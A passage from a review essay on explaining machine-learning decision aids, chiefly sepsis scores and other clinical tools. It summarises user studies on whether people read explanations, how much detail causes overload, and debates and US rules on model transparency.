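| 36 jurors, criminal justice | Would you give up accuracy for an explanation? | 8 chose the most accurate system |

Wording probably explains most of the difference between the clinician studies, but it can't explain the difference between the last two rows, where the same people answered the same question. That difference seems to come from the subject of the decision, although the witnesses may have contributed. In the health scenarios, the jurors heard from people affected by such decisions, such as a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from professionals who would use the system. The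 jurors were also thinking about automated decisions as members of the public, and a doctor who has to sign off on a recommendation may want more explanation than they did.

### A program's steps and a justification of its advice

People who ask for an explanation may want the program's steps, or they may want a reason to believe its advice. Builders of expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, encountered this difference early. MYCIN, a 1970s program that suggested treatments for infections, answered "why" and "how" questions by showing the chain of rules it had followed. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN's successor, NEOMYCIN, added an explicit account of the problem-solving strategy, such as how to choose which rules to apply.

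Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps the program took, a justification gives the grounds for believing a step, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated system that offered all three. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system's advice the most.

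For a sepsis score, a trace might show that a lactate reading of 4 sent the patient down the right-hand branch of 60 decision trees, which together added 18 points. A justification would be that lactate builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, as often happens in sepsis. A nurse can do very little with the trace, but she can check the justification against what she knows and what she sees at the bedside.

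This result should be applied with some caution today. The auditors' system was a simulation, and Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, identify reliance on simulated systems as a limitation of the early research. They also note that users with different levels of expertise choose different types of explanation. Users' attitudes can also shift in favour of advice that is wrong.

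A more basic difficulty is that a machine-learning model has only weights or branches fitted to past cases, whereas a person wrote each rule in an expert system and usually had a medical reason for it. Someone else has to supply the justification for the model, and it may be medically sound but wrong about how the model works. The lactate explanation could be true of sepsis in general even if this model relied mostly on the fact that doctors order lactate tests for patients they are already worried about.

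### What happened when people saw the workings

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether seeing the inner mechanics helps people understand a model, which interviews can't show. They recruited 199 people online and built a simple linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants for a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a bar showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while others saw only the applicant's details and the decision.

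Cheng and colleagues also varied whether participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improvements would help an applicant more. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so that participants could not guess that higher grades were better.

| What participants saw | Average correct answers out of 12 | Extra time compared with the list |
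|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | |
| Fixed applicants, workings hidden | 5.2 | 1 minute |
| Fixed applicants, workings shown | 6.0 | 3 minutes |
| Adjustable applicants, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5 minutes |
| Adjustable applicants, workings shown | 7.5 | 7 minutes |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that showing people the workings led to about one more correct answer. The benefit was slightly smaller within each type of display, at 0.8 of an answer with fixed applicants and 0.6 with adjustable ones. Their figure seems to be higher because the comparison group included the people who saw only the list. Letting people change the inputs helped more than showing them the workings, although it took several minutes longer. The differences in time between the fixed displays and the list were too small to rule out chance.

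Trust did not change; the five groups' averages differed by no more than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, well within chance. People who saw the workings understood the model better but didn't feel that they did. Some participants said they disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision, which a bar chart was unlikely to change. One objected that the unnamed attributes carried a lot of weight. This seems a good reason to withhold trust, and it shows why a developer shouldn't expect openness to make a model more popular.

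The experiment is the best evidence here that seeing a model's inner mechanics can improve users' understanding, but it used a model that was unusually easy to show. Its fifteen weighted attributes fit on one bar, unlike hundreds of decision trees. The participants also only had to predict the model's decisions, not judge whether they were right. In other experiments, on apartment prices, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

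### The arguments and their replies

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) collected arguments from 34 publications and found no consensus or trend towards one. They think it is acceptable for doctors to use unexplained models, provided the models don't make decisions by themselves.

People who think users don't need the inner mechanics often argue that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants because trials have shown that they work. One of the people Hallowell and colleagues interviewed would trust a diagnostic tool after a good randomised trial, just as they would a new heart drug.

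Critics reply that the results of drug trials carry over to new hospitals better than the results of model tests do. They cite a model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Another critic points out that a doctor prescribing lithium knows her own reasons and can decide against it if her patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. That seems right, but she can do so only if the developer tells her who they were. The comparison with drugs is therefore a poor argument for secrecy, and it supports giving users the equivalent of a trial report, with general information about training data and testing.

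Another argument is that doctors are opaque too. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees said that many clinical experts are black boxes who can hardly explain how they arrive at a diagnosis, and some of the electrocardiogram readers said much the same about their own gut feeling. However, a colleague can question a doctor, who has to answer for the decision. Even if her account of her reasoning is wrong, the conversation can bring out something she missed. A fault in a widely sold sepsis score may also affect patients at hundreds of hospitals, far more people than one doctor's blind spot would. This is a reason to test the score on many kinds of patient, which would reveal such a fault faster than reading the score's weights.

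The strongest argument for explanations is that they could help users decide what to do when they disagree with the model. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is seriously ill, but the model's score is only 12. Without any reason for the score, she can't tell whether it reflects something she missed or leaves out something she noticed. She is free to override it, as some writers point out, but that doesn't help her decide when she should. Blackman and Veerapen object more persuasively that clinicians often fail to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and that an explanation can itself be wrong. Experiments are needed to settle whether explanations help people catch errors. Either way, the nurse needs to know what information about this patient went into the score and what was missing, such as a blood result, but not how many trees the model has.

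Patient consent is a weaker reason to demand an explanation of a model's inner mechanics. Doctors seeking consent have never had to explain how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained diagnosis to a diagnosis of idiopathic disease, which has no known cause but which patients can still agree to have treated.

They also make a mathematical argument. Let $F$ be the set of all models that could perform a task, $E$ the subset that people can understand, and $A(f)$ the performance of model $f$. Then

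$$\max_{f \in E} A(f) \le \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

because the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. Requiring a model to be understandable can therefore never improve the best possible performance, and it may reduce it.

The inequality is correct, but a hospital chooses from the few models that developers have built, and among those the readable one may be just as good. More importantly, $A$ measures the model on its own, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions. For example, an opaque model might be right in 90% of cases and make mistakes the doctor never notices, while a readable one is right in 88% and lets her correct half of its mistakes. If she never overrules good advice, the readable model leads to the right decision in 94% of cases. These numbers are invented, and the doctor might well catch fewer mistakes.

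### What average accuracy leaves open

The case for putting accuracy first has grown stronger as diagnostic systems have improved. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

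A doctor who ignored such a system in favour of her own opinion would usually be making a mistake. Still, the system was wrong in one emergency case out of five, and she cannot tell from the average which cases those are. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the system is right 80% of the time for every kind of patient, or that it is right 90% of the time for three quarters of patients and 50% of the time for the rest. A doctor should trust the advice much less if her patient is in the second group.

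To find out, she needs accuracy figures for patients like hers and some indication of how certain the system is in this case. It would also help to know which findings the diagnosis depends on, in case one is wrong. If it depends on the patient never having smoked and she knows that he has, she can correct the mistake. She doesn't need access to the weights for any of this, so the electrocardiogram readers could be right to do without the inner mechanics and still need to know a good deal about the system.

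### What US rules require, and for how long

US rules require 31 facts about predictive tools in certified health record software, and these match the clinicians' requests for general information quite well. Clinicians want to know whether the training data resembles their own patients, how the developers tested the model, what it is for and where it may fail, and the list covers all of these. It leaves out the model's weights, which few clinicians asked for. Many did want the reasons for an individual score, but the list can't include those because it describes the model as a whole.

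This requirement is about to end. ONC, the federal office responsible for health information technology, proposed in December 2025 to remove it completely. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed the requirement as soon as the final rule came out, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. But most of the final rule's provisions take effect on 27 December, so in early December the requirement appears to be still in force, with about three weeks left.

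The office has a point about usefulness, since clinicians' requests for these facts don't prove that they would read them or make better decisions with them. But removing the list removes an easy way to find out whether they would. Another Mondaq article, *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, describes the requirement as one of the few federal transparency rules for AI in health care. Hospitals that want the same facts after December will have to ask for them in their contracts.

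### When the inner mechanics are worth giving

The best candidates for showing users the inner mechanics are models that a person can read, such as a score that adds up eight weighted inputs. Showing a doctor the formula takes little effort, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it will improve her understanding somewhat. Showing her the inner workings of a large neural network would give her millions of numbers that no one at the hospital could use.

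Some people need the mechanics because of their job. One of Schopp and colleagues' clinicians did not want to verify how a device reached its results, but expected engineers to understand it well enough to repair it and decide when to retire it. Like those engineers, a hospital committee choosing a sepsis score needs to understand the mechanics. It has weeks to examine the model, can hire a statistician, and may discover that the score depends heavily on whether a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. A nurse with a dozen patients benefits from that discovery even if she never sees the formula.

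People who want to challenge a decision also have a stronger claim to know the model's inner mechanics, particularly outside medicine. Someone who is refused a place on a rehabilitation programme may need to know how the model counts an old arrest, because the rule may be unfair even if the model applied it correctly. He could learn from a case explanation that the arrest counted against him, but he or his lawyer would need to know its weight to argue that it counted for too much.

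The mechanics are worth showing to a clinician at the bedside only if they would change what she does and leave room for more important facts. A developer can check this by asking her what she would do differently if the score came from a neural network instead of a set of decision trees. If she would do nothing differently, the screen should instead show the reasons for this patient's score and how often such scores are wrong.

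## Checking whether people use the explanations they ask for

A nurse who says that knowing the reasons for a score would change what she does may be wrong about her own behaviour. Careful interviewing reduces the bias towards accepting every explanation offered, but an interview is still very different from a night shift. The child-welfare screeners in Colorado asked for the model's steps but never rated the page on its logic as helpful. Once a developer has a working screen, they can easily check whether anyone looks at the explanation.

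The simplest method is to put the explanation behind a button and record who presses it and for which cases. Developers can also measure how long people spend on the explanation, track where they look on the screen, or collect the questions they ask while using the model.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on an optional explanation | Who opened it, and when | Whether they read it, or skipped it only because opening it was a nuisance |
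| Time on the explanation | The longest they can have spent reading | Whether they were reading, thinking about the case or answering the phone |
| Eye tracking | Which parts of the screen they looked at | Whether they understood them |
| Questions asked in real use | What they wanted to know, in their own words | Anything they checked elsewhere or never asked aloud |

An explanation can't improve a decision if nobody opens it, but none of these measures shows whether an opened explanation improved the decision. Finding that out takes a different kind of test.

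### How long people look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bremen wanted to compare several forms of explanation and found that many participants barely read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* analyses the decisions of 283 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw the records of 15 university students, including grades, family background and unpaid fees. For each student, they predicted whether the student would finish or drop out, saw a model's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The model was right about 73% of the time.

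Seventy-two participants saw the suggestion without an explanation. The others also saw a feature attribution, shown as a bar chart, written text or coloured highlighting in the student's record. Half of all final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8% of cases participants spent under five seconds on the explanation. These figures seem to include the participants who had no explanation, so those who had one probably took somewhat longer.

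In the later part of the study, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. This is less worrying than it sounds because the instruction came with the easiest of the 15 cases, everyone had already chosen the right answer, and the model's answer matched theirs. Some people may also have read the instruction but been unwilling to give an answer they knew was wrong.

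The more useful finding is that people took only 54% as long over the final decision when the model agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. Text takes longer to read than a coloured table, so reading time is a poor way to compare forms of explanation.

Reading time is also a poor measure of benefit. Participants got 75% of their final answers right when they took less than two seconds, and 67% when they took more than 20. Reading probably didn't make them worse, since people take longer over difficult cases, but slow reading didn't protect them much from bad advice either. Among participants with no experience of AI who saw the text, 77% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer when it was right, and 73% switched when it was wrong. They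 used the explanation in the sense that it seems to have changed their minds, but they didn't get much better at telling good advice from bad.

The participants were paid strangers with no responsibility for the students. A doctor who has to sign a discharge form might read more carefully, but she might also have less time. Spillner and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out which parts of an explanation people look at, but worry that people who know about it will read differently. They also ask whether forcing people to record a first choice changes what they do next. It may well do so, since participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to give it up.

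### When clinicians want the reasons

Staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina described the same pattern in their own work. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them, including physicians, pharmacists, nurses and social workers, between March and September 2025. The staff tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, which is when treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. The prototype covered three invented patients, at low, medium and high risk, and a separate view listed the inputs that influenced the prediction.

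The clinicians mostly wanted an explanation when the model's prediction differed from their own judgement. One said they might click to find out why if the model rated a patient high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low. If the two matched, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation."

Some prescribers also looked at explanations to find out what to fix, even when they agreed with the score. They valued an explanation that pointed to something the clinic could change more than the prediction. If half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, one clinician would deal with the transport first. Another would ask a social worker to find housing for a patient whose risk came partly from homelessness. The second clinician saw little use in the risk figure, because viral load already showed which patients were in trouble.

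The study has an important weakness as evidence of use, because the clinicians were still predicting their own behaviour. The prototype was a static mock-up, and Wu and colleagues did not count clicks. They also don't report how many clinicians shared the view about disagreement, and they quote only one. The explanation view showed raw LIME output with database variable names, which would not have made it inviting. The finding is still credible because it matches the Bremen timings, where people spent about half as long when the model agreed with them.

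Opening the explanation only after disagreeing with the score is a sensible way to save time, but it misses cases where the user and the score are wrong in the same direction. Suppose an elderly patient has sepsis without a fever. The nurse thinks he looks well, and his score is low because a blood result is missing. The low score matches her judgment, so she has no reason to open the explanation that would have shown her the result was missing.

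### Evidence within reach

How often people look at the evidence also depends on how easily they can reach it. In earlier experiments with language models, between 10% and 28% of participants clicked on links to outside sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found far more interest when the evidence was on the same screen.

Their 208 participants, also recruited through Prolific, each saw eight factual claims that a language model had judged true or false. For each claim, they had five minutes to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could click two boxes to reveal the documents the model had based its answer on.

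Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any, even though the researchers had designed the task to draw attention to the model. In the first trial sessions, the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, and people tended to read the documents and ignore the model's verdict and explanation. So the researchers changed the question and added the time limit.

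Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could name more than one thing. They named the evidence for 68% of decisions. In the two groups with real explanations, they named the explanation for about 60%. Clicks show only that a document was opened, and participants opened documents more often than they reported using them.

Some participants read the explanations instead of the full evidence. In the group that received no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Some participants described the explanations as useful summaries. Reading only a summary saves time if it is accurate, but the reader can't check its accuracy without opening the documents. People who trusted the model less were somewhat more likely to rely on the documents.

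Warren and colleagues can't say exactly why so many more people looked than in the earlier studies. Their documents were one click away without leaving the page, the explanations referred to them directly, and the task may have felt more serious. The researchers didn't compare easy and difficult access in one experiment. Still, a developer who sees few clicks on an explanation should try making it easier to reach before concluding that users don't want it.

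### Questions in real conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied. Records of ordinary chatbot conversations avoid this problem and show what people ask when no researcher has suggested a question. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 language model answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats users had shared and one of chats users had agreed to have recorded.

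In about three quarters of the messages, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support ("What is your source?", "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

Conversations varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such replies, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a writing task. The reason may be that people find out quickly that an answer was wrong when their code won't run, but have less cause to complain about a slightly dull paragraph, though there is no way to tell from the records.

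The true rate at which people check could be higher or lower than 28.7%. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches made elsewhere, so a user who looked something up and found it correct would appear to have accepted it without question. Users who left after reading an answer don't appear at all. A language model sorted the messages into categories. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checking and disputing, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

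Users also had few sources to open. Only 1.3% of the saved answers contained a web address, although about 32% contained wording that seemed to invoke research, experts or some other authority. Some products may have shown sources that the records left out. When an answer had no source, the easiest way to check it was to ask the chatbot, the same system that had made the claim. Biswas and Lin studied general chatbots, whereas a sepsis score usually has no box for questions. A hospital that added one would at least learn which questions nurses ask in practice.

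### Three motives for wanting to know

People may ignore an explanation for different reasons. In 2020 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that people decide whether to seek information by estimating how it will affect their ability to act, their feelings, and their understanding of the world. Each estimate can be positive, zero, or negative, so a person may seek information, be indifferent to it, or avoid it.

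*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies this idea to explanations of AI systems and argues that people misjudge all three benefits in predictable ways. Someone who assumes that an automated system is usually right will see no practical reason to read its explanation. Someone planning their finances may skip the section on limitations because it would make them anxious. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may think they already know how it works. People can also seek too much explanation, for example by repeatedly asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome they can't change.

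This is a position paper with no new data, and its framework can explain, after the fact, both why people read explanations and why they don't. To be useful, it has to predict who will read them. Each motive suggests a prediction that a hospital could test.

If people look for information that helps them act, nurses should open explanations more often when they can choose how to respond to an alert. A hospital could test this by requiring nurses on some wards to call the doctor at every alert and letting nurses on other wards decide whether to call. It would have to assign the policies to wards at random, because wards differ in other ways.

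If people avoid information that makes them feel bad, a page's title should affect how many people open it, even when the contents are the same. The hospital could test this by offering the same page of results to half of the nurses as "Patients this score caught" and to the other half as "Patients this score missed". Fewer nurses should open the second version. Reading about the missed patients is arguably more useful, so if nurses avoided that version, it would probably not be because they expected it to be less useful.

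If people open explanations to understand the score, those who feel they already understand it should open fewer, however little they actually know. A hospital could test this by asking half of the nurses to write down how the score works before a shift. Those who found they couldn't should then open more explanations than the others.

The findings on disagreement don't yet support one motive over the other. A score that contradicts a nurse's judgment may change what she does, and it also conflicts with her idea of how the score works. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to study surprising scores that call for no action.

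### Feeling that one already understands

The prediction about understanding depends on people being poor judges of what they know, and there is good evidence that they are. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

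People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated themselves less when the subject was facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that mechanisms are a special case and that the drop wasn't just the effect of a hard test. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves.

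Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of a machine-learning model produce the same illusion. They asked people without technical training to imagine lending money through a website. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven inputs. Shading showed the SHAP value of each input, which measures how far that input moved the prediction.

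The researchers watched 40 people work through the task, and another 107 did it online. Participants rated their understanding at several points, and between ratings they had to explain the model or predict its behaviour. Chromik (2021) reports in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* that ratings fell on average in both groups once these tests had begun. Participants who relied on quick impressions spent much less time and understood the model less well than those who worked through the examples carefully, but they rated their understanding higher and were more confident in their predictions.

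Low use of explanations is hard to interpret, because the people who stop reading first may be those who most need to continue. They may feel they understand the model when they don't, so asking "did you understand the explanation?" is a poor check. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite problem in people who understood a model better but didn't feel that they did.

Feature attributions may encourage the illusion of understanding. A nurse who has seen lactate and heart rate at the top of several explanations can name the parts of the score and may think she knows how it works. But as Chromik and colleagues point out, inputs can interact, so the same input can matter a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. A few explanations of single cases may not reveal this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI systems make answers easier to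 get, which is plausible but not an empirical result.

### What low use can mean

Suppose a sepsis score produces 1,000 alerts in a month and nurses open the explanation for 40 of them. A manager can't tell from this 4% rate alone whether to remove the explanations, because at least three situations could produce it and only one of them justifies removal.

The explanation may be useless because it repeats what the nurse can already see at the bedside, as the risk figure did for the HIV clinician who could read the viral load. It may also be useless because its reasons don't change what the nurse does next.

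Nurses may also need the explanation only rarely. If a missing blood result makes the score unreliable for 30 of the 1,000 alerts, nurses might open the explanation for 27 of those 30 and for 13 of the other 970. The overall rate would still be 4%, but they would be opening it in nearly every case where it matters, so removing it would do real harm.

The nurses may also need the explanations but neglect them. If they opened 40 at random, only one or two would be for the 30 unreliable scores. They might be too busy, trust the score too much, think they already understand it, or not look because it agrees with them. The click count would still be 40, as in the previous case.

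To tell these situations apart, the hospital has to work out afterwards which alerts had an explanation that should have changed the nurse's response, and count separately how often nurses opened those explanations. It should do the same for patients whom the score wrongly placed below the threshold, where no alert prompted anyone to look. Asking nurses why they skipped particular explanations would also help, provided they remember the patient. If they are missing the cases that matter, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to be enough while the explanation stays behind the same button. The warning about the missing blood result probably belongs beside the score, where nurses will see it even if they don't suspect a problem.

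## Finding how much information is too much

A nurse has only a few seconds to read a sepsis score and the information beside it. A warning about a missing blood result adds one line. She also wants to know which readings raised the score, and the hospital may want her to see how often the alerts are wrong. Each line could help her but takes time to read, and at some point another line will make her decisions worse. Researchers have looked for that point by varying how much people see about the same model.

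### Four ways to detect overload

The simplest measure is response time. If people take longer to decide after a developer adds something to the screen, the addition probably requires more effort from them. Researchers can also ask people how hard the task was, often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand and frustration. A stricter check is to have people predict the model's output for a new case, since anyone who has lost track of the information will predict badly. Researchers can also include cases where the model is badly wrong and see whether people correct it.

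These measures often give different results, partly because people can trade one for another. A nurse with no deadline may read a long explanation twice and still decide correctly, so her time and effort go up but her errors don't. On a busy shift, she would read it only once and might make mistakes instead.

Taking longer over a decision can also be a good sign. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that clinicians spent longer on breast scans when the display showed model confidence below 90% than when it showed no confidence figure. Those scans may have been harder, but a patient would want her doctor to take more time over an uncertain diagnosis.

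Predicting a model's outputs is also a different skill from correcting them. Someone who knows a formula by heart can predict all its outputs, including the wrong ones, and may start to reason by the same formula. Effort ratings are also limited because people don't find a line tiring if they never noticed it.

### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested the effects of extra detail in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants, recruited online, used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York.

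The first experiment had 1,250 participants and a two-by-two design. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its coefficients, or weights, were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

The researchers built the two models so that their predictions for the ordinary apartments matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. The four groups therefore differed only in what they saw of the model, so any difference in their behaviour beyond chance had to come from the display.

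After ten practice apartments with the real prices revealed, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict ($u_m$), saw its actual prediction ($m$), and then gave their own estimate of the price ($u_a$). The researchers calculated two measures from these:

$$\text{simulation error} = |m-u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m-u_a|$$

A small simulation error means the person can predict the model's output, and a small deviation means the person follows it. The table gives the averages for the ten apartments with ordinary layouts.

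| What people saw of the model | Simulation error | Deviation | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

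With the small model, people who saw the coefficients had a simulation error about a third lower than people who didn't. With the large model, seeing the coefficients gave no such benefit, and the average error was $22,000 higher.

The researchers expected people to follow the small, visible model more closely than the large, hidden one, but they found no reliable difference. Participants estimated prices much better with any version of the model than with none. They would have done better still by copying the model's predictions, because the two-input model missed the true prices of these ten apartments by only about $178,000 on average.

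### An apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments had odd layouts that made the model fail. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000:

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

Participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million for a small apartment with three bathrooms. With one bathroom, the model would predict $816,000 for the same apartment. It adds $700,000 for the other two bathrooms, although in such a small apartment they take space away from the living room and bedroom.

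People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help, and seeing the $350,000 should make it easy to work out what has gone wrong. The apartment has no true price, so the researchers could only measure how far people moved away from the model's price.

The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model valued it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. Participants in all four groups moved away from the model's prediction by similar amounts, but those who saw the coefficients ended up with larger errors. The people who had no model did best on this apartment.

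New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The main results were the same.

### Guessing first and flagging odd cases

The next 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before the researchers introduced the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's large mistakes about as well as people who didn't.

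One possible reason is that guessing first made people look closely at each apartment, so they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. Another is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they made their own estimate. Those who knew the small model's formula had guessed that it would predict high prices for the odd apartments, which may have raised their own estimates.

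To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people, who no longer guessed what the model would predict. Everyone used the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Half also saw a red message on the odd apartments, telling them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account.

Without the message, people valued the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million if they saw the coefficients and $1.32 million if they didn't. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. Anchoring on an earlier guess therefore can't explain the whole effect. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the message reduced the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

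Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that visible coefficients seem to have caused information overload. They mean overload of visual attention, not memory: people looked at the numbers and missed the odd layout.

The results fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody tracked where participants looked. The small model also had only two coefficients and an adjustment, which is not much to read. People who can follow the arithmetic may instead feel that the price is justified, and a message that the apartment is unusual would weaken that feeling too. A pilot study offers some support for this alternative. After people saw the two-input formula on a few apartments, their first estimates for new ones were closer to the model's predictions, even before they had seen those predictions.

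Developers should not assume that showing a model's formula will help users catch its mistakes. A specific warning about an unusual case may help more.

The evidence that more detail makes people do worse is weaker than the evidence on visible coefficients. Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their main comparisons, including whether visible coefficients would affect how well people corrected the odd apartments. But they went back to the first two experiments only after the fourth, to compare the people who saw all eight coefficients with everyone else who had a model.

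That group was the worst at predicting the model's output, the least likely to follow it, and the least accurate. Because this comparison was chosen after the data were seen, the difference is more likely to be due to chance, although it appeared in both experiments. The loss of accuracy was small, at no more than $16,000 on apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million.

### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

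The apartment experiments compared only two sizes of model. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied the amount of information in smaller steps, in explanations made of written rules. To keep participants from using what they already knew, the rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens. One rule might be that an alien who is calm on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Participants checked whether a recommended meal or drug fitted the rules.

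*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), from the same research group, then added two tasks. Participants also had to choose a suitable recommendation themselves, and to say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether a recommendation was right. The explanations had between two and ten lines. Some introduced new concepts by naming a combination of conditions and using that name in later rules. Others repeated the same conditions in several rules.

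The table shows the estimated extra time per correct answer for each addition.

| Added to the explanation | Alien meals | Alien medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds (may be chance) | 1.9 seconds (may be chance) |

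A new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. Going from two lines to ten would add eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five would add about 24. People were also faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when they gave it a name. The researchers had expected the reverse, since names make the rules shorter.

A sepsis display could have the same problem with the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. A nurse who has never used the index may take longer to understand "high shock index" than two lines giving the heart rate and blood pressure, but the short version is probably better for a nurse who uses it every day. The alien experiments can't show the effect of familiarity, because every concept in them was new to everyone.

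None of these additions reliably changed how many answers people got right. Participants did find longer explanations and new concepts harder to use, but they were told to put accuracy before speed and could take as long as they needed. In pilot studies, time pressure made people much less accurate. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, the additions that slowed people down would cause more errors.

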